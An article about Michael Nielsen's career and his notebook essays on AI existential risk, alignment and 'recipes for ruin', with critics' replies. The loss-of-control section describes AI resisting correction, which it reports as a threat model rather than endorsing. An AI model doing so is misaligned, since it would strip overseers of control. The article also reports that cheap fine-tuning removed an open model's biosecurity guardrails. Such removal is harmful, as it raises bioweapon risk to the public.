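# Michael Nielsen's notebook: its working notes and how AI safety researchers have received them

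## Who is Michael Nielsen, and what led from quantum computing to a public notebook?

Michael Nielsen is an Australian physicist and writer, and a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. He co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing and later wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online book about the technique behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). He publishes essays and working notes on his personal website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*. Its front page lists his current subjects as existential risks, metascience (the study and improvement of how science is organised) and tools for thought. The site also has an index of earlier work. Nielsen's *Projects timeline* lists 258 public items, totalling about 1.72 million words, from physics papers of the 1990s to essays of 2026.

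Nielsen has changed fields several times. He left quantum computing in 2007 and neural networks in 2015, both times just as money and institutions were arriving. He attributes this partly to temperament, saying he prefers subjects that universities and funders do not yet know how to classify.

### Quantum computing, 1992 to 2007

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as those of single atoms or photons, and should solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can. Few physicists had heard of the idea in 1992, when Nielsen was an 18-year-old undergraduate at the University of Queensland. In *Michael Nielsen*, an oral history for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he told Zierler (2022) that a lecturer, Gerard Milburn, gave him between 500 and 1,000 pages of photocopied papers. In one, the physicist David Deutsch asked what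 a computer is and how the notion arises in nature. As a teenager, Nielsen had already read Alvin Toffler's predictions that the internet would change how people construct knowledge, and he says this interest came before his interest in quantum computing and helped lead to it.

Nielsen took his doctorate at the University of New Mexico under Carl Caves. His thesis, *Quantum Information Theory* (1998), covers how much quantum information a noisy channel can carry, limits on computations shared among several parties, and when errors in a quantum state can be corrected. Even a slight outside disturbance can spoil a quantum state, and most physicists, Nielsen included, had assumed that nothing could protect it. It came as a surprise when Peter Shor and others showed how to do so between 1995 and 1997. Nielsen remembers the thesis as "a little bit of a grab bag", a set of related problems that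 he happened to be able to solve.

His best-known theorem, which came soon afterwards, is about converting one entangled state into another. Two people each hold half of an entangled pair of particles. They can talk by telephone, but each can act only on their own half. Every entangled state of the pair has a list of probabilities attached to it, and mathematicians and economists had long used a theory called majorization to compare how spread out two such lists are. Nielsen proved that the two people can convert one state into another with certainty exactly when the starting list is at least as spread out as the target list.

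The textbook grew out of a six-month workshop in Santa Barbara in 1996, where Nielsen and Isaac Chuang stayed longer than anyone else. An editor from Cambridge University Press then asked Chuang to turn a thesis into a book, and Chuang proposed writing one with Nielsen. *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* came out in 2000 and covers quantum circuits, algorithms, information theory and error correction in roughly 700 pages. By 2022 it had about 50,000 citations. Nielsen attributes much of this to timing, because the foundations had settled in the late 1990s and the same book two years earlier would have been the wrong book. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen introduced it as perhaps the best-known text on the subject.

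### Leaving physics for open science

After posts at Los Alamos, Caltech and Queensland, Nielsen moved in 2007 to the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Canada. His research was going well. He had recently found a way to cut the number of optical components in a single quantum logic gate from hundreds of millions or more to a few hundred, and others built on it to found the company PsiQuantum. But that September he announced in *Changing fields* (Nielsen, 2007) that he was ending twelve years of work on quantum information, writing, "I believe I can contribute more elsewhere." Quantum computing had grown from a handful of people into one of the hottest fields in physics, and he intended to develop new tools for scientific collaboration and publication. According to his older biographical page, he gave up his tenured post in 2008.

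According to later accounts, the staff learned on Nielsen's first morning at Perimeter that the institute would not renew the contract of its founding director, Howard Burton, whose way of setting it up had been a large part of its appeal to Nielsen. After this shock, Nielsen spent months thinking about what to work on. Nielsen told Zierler that a few hundred theorists were then working full-time on quantum information, and arguably nobody on open science, the practice of sharing papers, data and code freely and early. In *Developing creative identity*, an essay on the change, Nielsen (2026) describes an obsession with the idea that a radically better system for making discoveries must be possible. A footnote adds that the institution would not allow such work, and that Nielsen had to either leave or take up more conventional topics. The brief notice of 2007 doesn't mention this refusal,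 so the only source for it is Nielsen's recollection almost two decades later.

Nielsen was impressed by Linux and Wikipedia and first focused on tools, but he soon concluded that incentives were the bigger problem, because scientists share what earns them a reputation. He recalls someone who regretted time "wasted" answering questions on MathOverflow, a public website for research mathematics, though the answers may well have added more to human knowledge than that person's papers did. Centuries earlier, Galileo announced what turned out to be the rings of Saturn by sending colleagues an anagram. If one of them later made the same discovery, Galileo could unscramble it and prove he had been first. Open publication replaced such habits only because people in the seventeenth century worked to change what science rewarded, and Nielsen thought the internet made a second such change necessary.

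From 2008 to 2012 Nielsen wrote and lectured as an advocate for open science, chiefly to make the phrase familiar to people who run scientific institutions. His book *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) combined the case for openness with a theory of how groups solve problems, and the *Financial Times* and the *Boston Globe* named it among the best books of the year. Nielsen does not think he was a good advocate, since campaigns need coalitions and he preferred ideas. Since about 2013 he has contributed to open science by practising it, "sharing work as widely and as early as possible", and a public notebook of unfinished thinking follows naturally from that decision.

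### The neural networks book and OpenAI

Nielsen wrote his first neural network as a teenager and returned to the subject seriously between 2011 and 2015. His book on neural networks began as short lectures to a group of friends. He put the first chapter online for free on 25 November 2013. In the announcement, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (Nielsen, 2013), he asked readers to support the rest through a crowdfunding campaign.

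The book uses one task throughout, teaching a computer to recognise handwritten digits. Rules that separate every scrawled 4 from every scrawled 9 are hard to write, but a neural network can learn the difference from examples. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The program feeds in an image of a digit and measures the error in the network's answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over thousands of images.

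Readers built such a program in a few dozen lines of Python and improved it chapter by chapter. Further chapters gave a visual proof that neural networks can compute any function and explained why deep networks, which have many layers, are hard to train. In *What this book is about*, the book's introductory page, Nielsen told readers who wanted a tutorial on a particular software library to look elsewhere, because core principles outlast libraries. A commenter on the 2013 announcement objected that a rival design, the sum-product network, had already overtaken deep learning. Nielsen answered, in *neural networks and deep learning first chapter goes live*, that people who had really mastered ideas such as backpropagation would keep up with whatever came next. He was right, since backpropagation is still used to train the largest language models and sum-product networks remain a specialist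 topic.

*Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (Nielsen, 2023) reports that Google Analytics had recorded 7 million users and 26 million page views for the book. These figures don't show how many people learned the subject, and the book reported no new research. Some of its readers are better evidence of its influence. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the text of a talk at Astera, Chris Olah and Greg Brockman both credit the book with helping to bring them into the field. Olah became a leading researcher on what happens inside neural networks and a co-founder of Anthropic. Brockman co-founded OpenAI. He is listed in the book's *Bugfinder Hall of Fame* for readers who reported errors, so he evidently read it with some care.

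Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined any further involvement with the company. In a footnote to the talk, he writes that the danger to humanity was "certainly not solely" the reason, and that at the time he thought it concerning but probably a long way off. He stayed close to the work, and in 2018 watched Alec Radford invent GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. He also joined a few small projects, such as a 2017 paper with Shan Carter on interfaces that let people design fonts with the help of a neural network. Nielsen writes that he did not do more because he felt the long-run effects might be terrible, and he could not work well on something he had such mixed feelings about.

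He is not sure the decision was right. He admits that work on superintelligence would be fun and lucrative, and that it might even be the only way to help bring about a good future. The talk ends with two physicists he admires who made different choices. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, and later led the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, whose brother died in the war in 1944, regretted that the bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen sides with Rotblat, though he is not completely certain.

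### Tools for thought and metascience

From 2015 Nielsen worked on software that helps people to think, first at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York, and then at YC Research in San Francisco, the non-profit research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sam Altman, who headed Y Combinator at the time, was also a co-founder of OpenAI. The main result of Nielsen's work was *Quantum Country* (2019), an online introduction to quantum computing that he wrote with the designer and programmer Andy Matuschak. The text contains review questions, which readers meet again after days, then weeks, then months. This method, called spaced repetition, lets them remember what they have read with almost no effort. The subject was convenient because Nielsen could write about quantum computing with hardly any thought, which left the two free to experiment with the form.

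Nielsen returned to his concerns of 2007 through metascience. A typical question in the field is whether expert panels are the best way to award research grants, and how to find out. In *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu asked why scientific institutions change so slowly. The grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health, for instance, have hardly changed in decades, though Nielsen has never met anyone who thinks they are perfect, even among the people who run them. By then he was at Astera, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, which supports metascience as one of its programmes.

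Nielsen's career is hard to label, and for years that distressed him. Physics had given him colleagues, heroes and a shared sense of what good work looks like, and he lost all of these when he left. In *Developing creative identity* he considers several labels, among them scientist, activist, economist and writer, and settles on "explorer and researcher who also writes". His model is Stewart Brand's *How Buildings Learn*, a study of how buildings change after they are built. The subject didn't belong to any one discipline, so Brand used photographs, field reports and whatever else helped, and the book took a form of its own. Nielsen says it took him almost twenty years to see his own work in the same way. Like Brand's book, much of what he now publishes is an attempt to find something out by writing about it.

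### The turn to risk

All these projects aimed to speed up science and technology, but in November 2023 Nielsen told a workshop that he had begun to doubt that aim. His doubts had started about a year earlier. In the oral history of October 2022, he had called AI one of the most exciting things in science and raised no alarm when asked about the state of the field. Now he wondered whether a deep enough understanding of nature would one day let individuals easily make catastrophic weapons. His notes on AI risk date from this period, and the same change of mind led him to withdraw the neural networks book in November 2026. In the note that replaced it, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that when he wrote the book he expected human-level AI to be many decades away.

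Nielsen assumes his readers know some vocabulary. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. In *Which Future?* Nielsen emphasizes an ASI's ability to learn, saying it could rapidly learn to far outperform an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, except those, like noughts and crosses, where people are already about as good as possible. He takes no position there on whether today's language models are close to ASI. *Existential risk*, which Nielsen often shortens to "xrisk", is the risk of human extinction, though he frequently also uses the term for lesser catastrophes. It comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

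Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns *loss of control*, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Having more power helps with almost any goal, and being switched off gets in the way, so a capable enough system would gather resources and resist correction until people could no longer stop it. Humans have wiped out many species out of convenience rather than hatred, and a superintelligence might do the same to humans. The idea goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it much of its modern influence. Nielsen finds loss of control plausible, though well-informed people disagree sharply about how likely it is.

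People who fear this outcome usually respond with *technical alignment*, which means working on the AI systems themselves to make them controllable and keep them from harmful acts, including those a user requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Another, Constitutional AI, has the model criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. Much of this work happens at the *frontier labs*, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment work also makes their products more useful and less embarrassing, so they have commercial reasons to pay for it whether or not they fear a catastrophe.

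## How are the working notes written, and who reads them?

The notebook is a plain website. Its front page has a few lines of biography and a selection of recent essays, and visitors can browse the rest by date, on a visual timeline or as a list of selected projects. A mailing list announces new essays. Tags at the top of the essays group them by subject, and the existential risk tag covers ten pieces from August 2023 to February 2026, totaling about 94,000 words. The longer essays have footnotes and end with a suggested citation.

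Nielsen wants the index to list all his public work. It includes both notes that took a few hours and projects that took years, and many entries link to journals, magazines, Twitter threads and his other websites. Of the 258 items on the timeline in August 2026, only about 45 are on the notebook, and they make up roughly 250,000 of the 1.72 million words. The quantum computing textbook alone accounts for an estimated 300,000.

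The timeline also gives each item a mark out of ten for significance. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assigned these marks, and Nielsen labels them as Claude's. The textbook gets 10, the 2024 essay on optimism 8 and the timeline itself 3. In its one-line reasons, Claude often calls a piece "widely read" or "influential" but gives no figures, so the reasons are poor evidence of readership.

The notebook seems to date from autumn 2021. Nielsen was posting new notes on his other sites until that July. The notebook's regular notes begin on 30 September with rough notes on the Alcubierre "warp drive", a hypothetical way of travelling faster than light. A file of short notes and a note on how to use the site followed within two weeks. One page, a list of very slow human projects such as cathedrals, is dated February 2020, but the notebook also holds physics papers from 1997 and 2007, so a page's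 date does not show when Nielsen added it.

### Why it is not a blog

In *How to use a personal website to enhance your ability to think* (2021), Nielsen explained that he wanted his site to help him think, whereas most personal sites exist to make connections or advance a career. He considered blogs badly suited to this. People subscribe to a whole blog, so its author is tempted to write what will suit all of them, which makes the writing less deep. Academic journals do better because most people can tell from the title and abstract that they can skip a paper. Nielsen calls this "anti-marketing". He does it with a few lines at the top of a note that say how rough it is and whom it is for. These lines also help the writer by removing some of the embarrassment that interrupts the flow of ideas.

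Nielsen could have kept such notes private, but he thinks almost nobody writes productively for themselves alone. People rely on others to maintain their standards, and explaining an idea to someone else exposes the holes in it. His example is the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote much of her work for herself and often argued in the abstract. Nielsen speculates that a wider audience would have made her write down her examples, which in his experience often uncovers problems in an argument.

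The notes are long, partly because Nielsen prefers long posts. In *Michael Nielsen, standing on one foot*, a post for the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, Nielsen (2018) remarked that blog posts "don't really get going until about 5,000 words in". His way of working also makes the notes long. While writing an essay on AI risk in 2023, he explained that he never uses an outline because a sentence that seemed obvious turns out to be slightly wrong once he writes it down, and correcting it can change the whole argument. If the finished essay still matched an outline, he would conclude that he had learned nothing.

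### An invented interview, a long report, a running file and a talk

Nielsen meant to spend a few weeks working out what he thought about the risk from superintelligence, but it took several months. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) presents his thinking as an imaginary interview. He had struggled to write an ordinary essay, which he felt would imply more confidence than the subject allows, so he condensed conversations with many people into questions and answers. Asked for his probability of doom, he declines to give a number, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. When the questioner complains that an answer was no argument for existential risk, Nielsen agrees. Asked whether he opposes practical alignment work, he replies "No! Not exactly" and admits that he is torn.

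The form suits someone who has not made up his mind, but it gives critics few specific claims to dispute. For example, Nielsen expects ASI within three decades and "perhaps much sooner", unless a disaster or a major effort slows it down, and a great many outcomes would fit that forecast. He also writes both sides of the exchange, so nobody else can press him on a point he would rather avoid.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) is the longest piece in the notebook, with about 34,000 words, more than a hundred footnotes and an appendix of definitions. Nielsen calls it "a report on partial progress" and concedes in the preface that an ideal version for the public would be much shorter. The length let him record a change of mind as it happened. Eighteen months earlier his instinct had been to slow AI down, but by the end of the essay he had more sympathy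 for developing safety and capabilities together, provided that safety keeps up. He also says he badly wanted to conclude that he should go back into AI, and briefly half-convinced himself, before deciding against it.

A sequel promised in an unfinished report may not come. The essay lists twelve more pieces Nielsen might write, on questions such as how to tax dangerous AI and whether open-source AI is a good idea. Twenty months later, the timeline listed none of them under those titles, though he was still working on one of the subjects, surveillance that keeps people safe without giving the watchers too much power.

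*Sporadica* is a single page to which Nielsen has added short notes, most of them dated, since October 2021. By August 2026 it had grown to about 12,000 words, on subjects from framing stories in films to the value of merging computer files. He can post an idea there at once if it is too small for an essay. On 14 September 2023, four days before the invented interview appeared, he wrote that he thought proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety", a huge central programme that would gather the top experts in one place, were a terrible idea. He argued that the physicists of the 1940s already had good models of nearly all the physics they needed, whereas people understand very little about even the basics of AI safety, so he preferred many parallel efforts with very different ideas. He had condensed the post from a longer note that he said he might publish, but nothing with that title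 is on the timeline.

Notes this short often leave out the evidence. In one, Nielsen claims that the mainstream media did far more than Facebook to bring about Donald Trump's election in 2016, then admits that he has given his conclusions without a detailed argument. In another, from February 2023, he imagines a society worn out by constantly having to learn new AI systems. He describes this as a model for thinking about possible futures, not a prediction, so it is hard to judge as right or wrong.

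*Which Future?* began as a talk in January 2026. At under 8,000 words, it is the closest Nielsen has come to the shorter version he wished for in 2024. The talk included a section on particular viruses that could cause a pandemic, his second example of people stumbling on destructive powers they had not foreseen. The first was Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen cut the virus section from the written text and left a paragraph explaining why. All the material was public, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He adds that critics can call a discussion of risk too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them. Omitting them was safer, but readers now have to take the more topical of his two examples on trust.

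Publishing on a web page also lets Nielsen make corrections. In the talk, he used the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, to show how an industry learns from accidents, and he blamed the aircraft's square windows. A reader, Soren Bjornstad, told him that the window explanation was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. In March 2026 Nielsen added a dated correction and left the original paragraph above it. His broader point still holds, because the crashes did lead the manufacturer to strengthen the cabin.

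Nielsen repeats some passages across his notes. His 2023 and 2024 essays recall, in almost the same words, the disasters he feared when he was young, including acid rain and nuclear war, and how many of them never happened. Both argue that pessimism often involves hubris, since people who cannot see a solution assume there is none. He had made the same point in a short post in 2009, and he made it again in the 2026 talk. He acknowledges some of the reuse in footnotes, and the repetition lets each essay stand alone.

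The full argument for some of his main claims is harder to find. Nielsen's central fear is a "recipe for ruin", his phrase for a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. In the 2024 essay he writes that people will probably discover one if today's institutions continue, but he declines to argue this in detail because he would have to convey an entire scientific culture. In *Which Future?* he calls such a discovery "very likely" and offers a few historical examples. He leaves the question of whether ASI will speed up science to "a separate talk". A critic therefore has to piece the case together from essays written at different times and with different degrees of confidence.

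### Evidence of readers

The front page shows no visitor or subscriber numbers. The traffic figures for the neural networks book come from a separate website, so they don't measure the notebook's readership.

Podcast invitations give some idea of the notebook's reach. The timeline lists 14 recorded conversations since 2018, including two in Nielsen's own series, the Good Conversation Project. The earlier hosts mostly asked about tools for thought and the state of science. In March 2025, less than four months after the essay on wise optimism came out, Sina Habibian devoted an episode of his podcast *Into the Bytecode* to the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, interviewed Nielsen that June, seven weeks after he published another long essay on the subject. Some people in the field were clearly following the notes, but the invitations do not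 show how many listeners then read them. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is much bigger, invited Nielsen in April 2026, but to talk about how science progresses.

Nielsen thanked 32 people for conversations that informed the 2023 notes and expected many of them to disagree, "perhaps vociferously". The acknowledgements in the 2024 essay name more than 120 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also include people on opposite sides of the argument about slowing AI down, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the campaigner Holly Elmore. But these conversations took place over many years, and the people he talked to may not have read his work. Only a handful of people certainly read the essays closely. The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes and three others commented on *Which Future?*,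 and Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biosecurity company, found an error in the 2023 notes after publication.

Alignment researchers have debated Nielsen's risk essays on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, so his notes do reach the people he criticises. The notes' influence is harder to establish. Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* that his argument about alignment does not seem to have much traction at the frontier labs.

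### "Notes on Effective Altruism"

*Notes on Effective Altruism* (Nielsen, 2022) found an audience among effective altruists, although Nielsen wrote at the top that he was not aiming the notes at them. Members of the movement use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. Many of them work on existential risk, including the risk from AI. In the essay, which runs to about 8,000 words, Nielsen asked what he liked about the movement, why he found its mindset so foreign and why he had not joined. He mixed stories of friends who gave away a kidney or a large part of their income with criticism of the movement's philosophical foundations. He also welcomed detailed corrections.

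Nielsen also wanted to start thinking about alternatives, and a January 2023 entry in *Sporadica* contains part of an answer. He distrusts moral systems that start from axioms and work out the consequences, as mathematics does. He has more faith in the way almost everybody learns to be good, by muddling through, watching other people and talking with friends and family.

Effective altruists read the essay despite the warning. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, hosts the full text and an Italian translation. In August 2022, eleven weeks after the essay appeared, Ajeya Cotra discussed effective altruism with Nielsen on Spencer Greenberg's podcast. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the movement's causes.

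Nielsen's relationship with effective altruists continued after the disagreement. In the 2023 notes on AI risk, he gave special thanks to Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, for their encouragement. A year later he credited Berger with prodding him "wisely (and patiently)" about AI and existential risk for many years. On that subject, effective altruists influenced the notebook at least as much as it influenced them.

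## What do the notes argue about AI risk, and how have alignment researchers answered?

Nielsen's main claim about ASI, which has hardly changed since 2023, is that the danger lies more in how much power it confers than in whether people or machines wield that power. In 2023 he was torn about whether alignment research helps, but by 2025 he thought that people who care about safety should almost always work on something else. He makes the case most fully in a talk, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), which he published in April 2025 and extended in June with answers to critics. *Which Future?* took the case further in February 2026.

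### Why neither side can prove its case

In his 2023 notes, written as an invented interview, Nielsen tries to explain why experts disagree so much about whether ASI could end humanity. Physicists once found it hard to accept that a moving clock runs slow, but the evidence settled the matter quickly. AI experts still disagree, and Nielsen saw few of them change their minds on any major question. At first he blamed poor work. He later concluded that the subject itself is hard to settle by argument, for three reasons he calls "persuasion paradoxes".

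The most convincing case for extinction risk would be a detailed plan for causing extinction, so improving the argument also adds to the danger. A strong enough argument would also lead people to prevent the disaster, making the prediction wrong. If someone had shown convincingly in the early 1940s that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. And if a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman mind, so the example shows little about what ASI would add.

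These paradoxes explain why good evidence is missing, but they don't replace it. Nielsen accepts this, writing that they hamper arguments on both sides and would do so even if the worry were "total baloney". The paradoxes are also less strict than they look. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb before it existed, with specific claims about which materials would split and how a runaway reaction would follow. Their warning also helped start the American bomb project, so a convincing argument does not always prevent what it predicts.

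Nielsen tried to get round the deadlock by setting AI aside. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle for simple instructions that would let a bright teenager destroy the world with $10,000 and a month's work. Whether such a recipe for ruin exists depends on physics and present technology, and is a separate question from whether an ASI could find it. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* imagines a counterexample to the common assumption that huge destruction needs huge amounts of energy. In the novel, a seed crystal of a fictional ice, solid at room temperature, freezes all the water it touches and then the oceans. If such ice formed easily, it would have formed by accident long ago. Nielsen finds that only partly reassuring, because most of the arrangements of molecules that somebody could design have never arisen by chance.

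The notes also pose an "alignment dilemma", in which people who fear ASI could be making a mistake whether they do practical alignment research or refuse to. The research may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, since researchers can test their ideas on real models and see which ones fail. But it also makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, which brings ASI closer.

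### A vulnerable world

Nielsen wrote notes on Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in December 2023 and on *differential technological development* in January 2024. His long essay of December 2024 extends both. The hypothesis is that some discoverable technology would by default destroy the civilization that finds it. Nielsen's version is more extreme, as he acknowledged in the 2025 postscript, because his recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy, while Bostrom allows for a technology that is expensive and hard to make.

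By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not end humanity. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten to, though maintaining that threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes advances in biology are now putting world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

The claim that a recipe for ruin exists is the least secure part of the argument, because it rests on intuition. Nielsen thinks people's training shapes their view of the claim, because physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much potential lies hidden in matter that most economists lack. In 2025 he described a detailed email exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously, who considers the claim extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

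When Matrice Jacobine (2025) shared *ASI existential risk* on the EA Forum, a commenter called Sharmake doubted that many such recipes exist. Sharmake argued that no plausible technology except biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology could provide one, unless people are deeply wrong about the laws of physics. The exception for biotechnology is large, since many of Nielsen's own examples come from biology.

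The order in which discoveries come also matters. An effective missile shield has different consequences depending on whether it arrives before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles. Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which requires telling the two apart in advance. The 2024 essay quotes at length a 1955 article by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely linked to separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen admires the passage, although it counts against his own remedy.

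The essay ends with advice to work on differential technological development and on *non-market safety*, which is safety that no company makes money by providing. The blog post *p2103 optimism* (2024) quotes this advice with enthusiasm.

### Dangerous knowledge and removable guardrails

Nielsen's argument, made in 2025 and 2026, starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature enables both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the bombs. Someone who can control a process well enough to improve an outcome can often use the same control to make it worse. Historical examples support this as a tendency, but they don't show whether the good or the harm will be greater. In a footnote, Nielsen calls that an empirical question about "the structure of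 reality".

He then predicts that ASI would make discoveries much faster. Scientists often object that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Nielsen agrees about medicine, since nobody can deduce from the laws of physics how the human body happened to evolve. But in fields that already have accurate theories, he expects thought alone to produce much of the progress. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, was implicit in existing ideas about computing before people noticed it. An ASI would also be easy to copy, so one artificial von Neumann could soon become many. In early 2026 he saw "very early signs" of such an acceleration.

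The argument's best evidence concerns guardrails, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training, known as fine-tuning, for an openly released language model. This made the model far more helpful to someone seeking a biological weapon. The Arc Institute left some dangerous material out of the training data for Evo 2, its AI model of genomes, but warned that further training might undo the precaution.

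This evidence comes from models that anyone could download, so it does not cover systems that a company keeps on its own computers, where it can control who retrains them. Nielsen replies that the know-how spreads anyway. He argues that armies and open-source groups will want fewer restrictions and can reuse the techniques that produced the restricted model. He adds that builders find it easier to aim at understanding reality than at being "aligned", because reality is the same for everyone and each group defines "aligned" differently.

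A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Nielsen's essay suggested that an aligned ASI could refuse to develop any technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. People conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, so an ASI should be able to foresee such dangers. The Castle Bravo test is a counterexample, since its designers misjudged their own bomb, but an ASI might do better.

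A bigger problem with the suggestion is that restraint by one ASI would not restrain a second one whose makers left the principle out. Nielsen argues in the postscript that others will build ASI too, unless a single organisation rises to "totalitarian dominance".

### Matches and the cost of fire

According to Nielsen, the best objection to his view is that humanity will cope as it usually has, by dealing with problems as they appear, as governments did when they agreed on the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. He expects this approach to work well at first. But a new defence often needs laws, agreements and infrastructure, which institutions may take decades to supply, and ASI could produce new threats much faster.

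His favourite illustration is fire. A match costs almost nothing, but one person with a match can cause millions or even billions of dollars of damage. Nielsen points out that societies deal with this through fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes, rather than by putting guardrails on matches. He writes that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. The 2025 postscript divides what appears to be the same National Fire Protection Association estimate into $273 billion for defence and $55 billion in losses, so the higher figure seems to include the damage. On either figure, defence costs far more than a match. Nielsen calls this kind of protection *external alignment*, meaning work to make the world outside an AI system safe.

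The analogy only partly fits. Manufacturers made matches safer, and most now light only on the strip on the box, but this prevents accidents without stopping an arsonist. That part of the analogy supports Nielsen's point that safety depends on an object's surroundings as well as on the object. But fire is also a dangerous technology that society lives with at a cost it can afford, about 1.9% of national income in the United States.

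Much therefore depends on how quickly new threats would arrive, since people had millennia to learn to live with fire. Nielsen addresses this only with hand-drawn curves of rising danger, which he calls "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". He also notes, against his own argument, that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but law and government improved instead. He thinks it foolish to assume they will improve fast enough again.

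Chris Leong, another commenter on the EA Forum, argued that differential technological development and similar defences only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI, if one were possible, could do better than any human institution and provide a lasting solution. Jacobine promised an answer on LessWrong, and evidently argued in a reply there that such an ASI would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. The likely result would be an ASI loyal to one state or company. On this view, the whole purpose of the defences is to buy time for people to reform their institutions before anyone builds ASI.

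### Does alignment work bring ASI closer?

Nielsen argues that alignment researchers' work speeds up ASI and leaves the larger danger in place. He regards most technical alignment as *market-supplied safety*, which companies provide because customers or governments won't accept the product without it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, quickly learned racist abuse from its users, and Nielsen thinks this failure encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI. Human feedback then made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped set off a race towards ASI. In 2023 he compared alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

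This history makes it plausible that alignment work helped to sell ChatGPT. It doesn't show how much sooner ASI will arrive as a result, and Nielsen gives no estimate. He wrote in 2023 that if ChatGPT had behaved as badly as Tay, AI would have been a minor story deep inside the newspapers, but that is a guess. Companies wanted chatbots that follow instructions, so someone else might soon have found a similar method.

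Nielsen also applies the charge to nearly all technical alignment, not just a few commercial techniques. The commenter who imagined an ASI that restrains itself accepted his point for many kinds of alignment research, especially methods already used in frontier models, but hoped that more careful work could avoid the problem. Other writers on AI safety share part of his suspicion. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that aligning AI is unlikely to succeed without a mature science of artificial minds, and that most research on directing AIs probably makes them more capable too. Like Nielsen's claim, this second claim is a judgement, and neither essay measures the effect.

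Paul Christiano published an essay in 2023 on whether he regretted his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, given the acceleration it had caused. Nielsen admired the essay's integrity but found it "thoughtful but unconvincing". Researchers at the frontier labs seem to have answered Nielsen mostly in conversation, so we know their replies mainly from his accounts. They usually reply that governance and policy also matter. Nielsen responds that "the structure of reality is not legislated", and that policy is only a small part of external alignment.

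Sharmake was partly persuaded and no longer regards alignment as the top priority, but still thinks it does more good than harm. Both views can be right, since alignment work could bring ASI forward and still be worth doing if it made a disaster sufficiently less likely. Nielsen answers that because companies already pay for alignment, an extra researcher will nearly always do more good elsewhere. But the market pays for safety that customers or governments can see the need for, and he expects many of ASI's harms to stay hidden in the models for a long time. By his own distinction between market and non-market safety, research into hidden faults would count as non-market.

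The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a professor of political science at the University of Amsterdam, questions the distinction itself. On his blog *Digressions & Impressions*, he largely shares Nielsen's alarm. But in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026), he objects that much market-supplied safety exists only because legal, technical and political institutions came to charge the cost of accidents to those who can prevent them.

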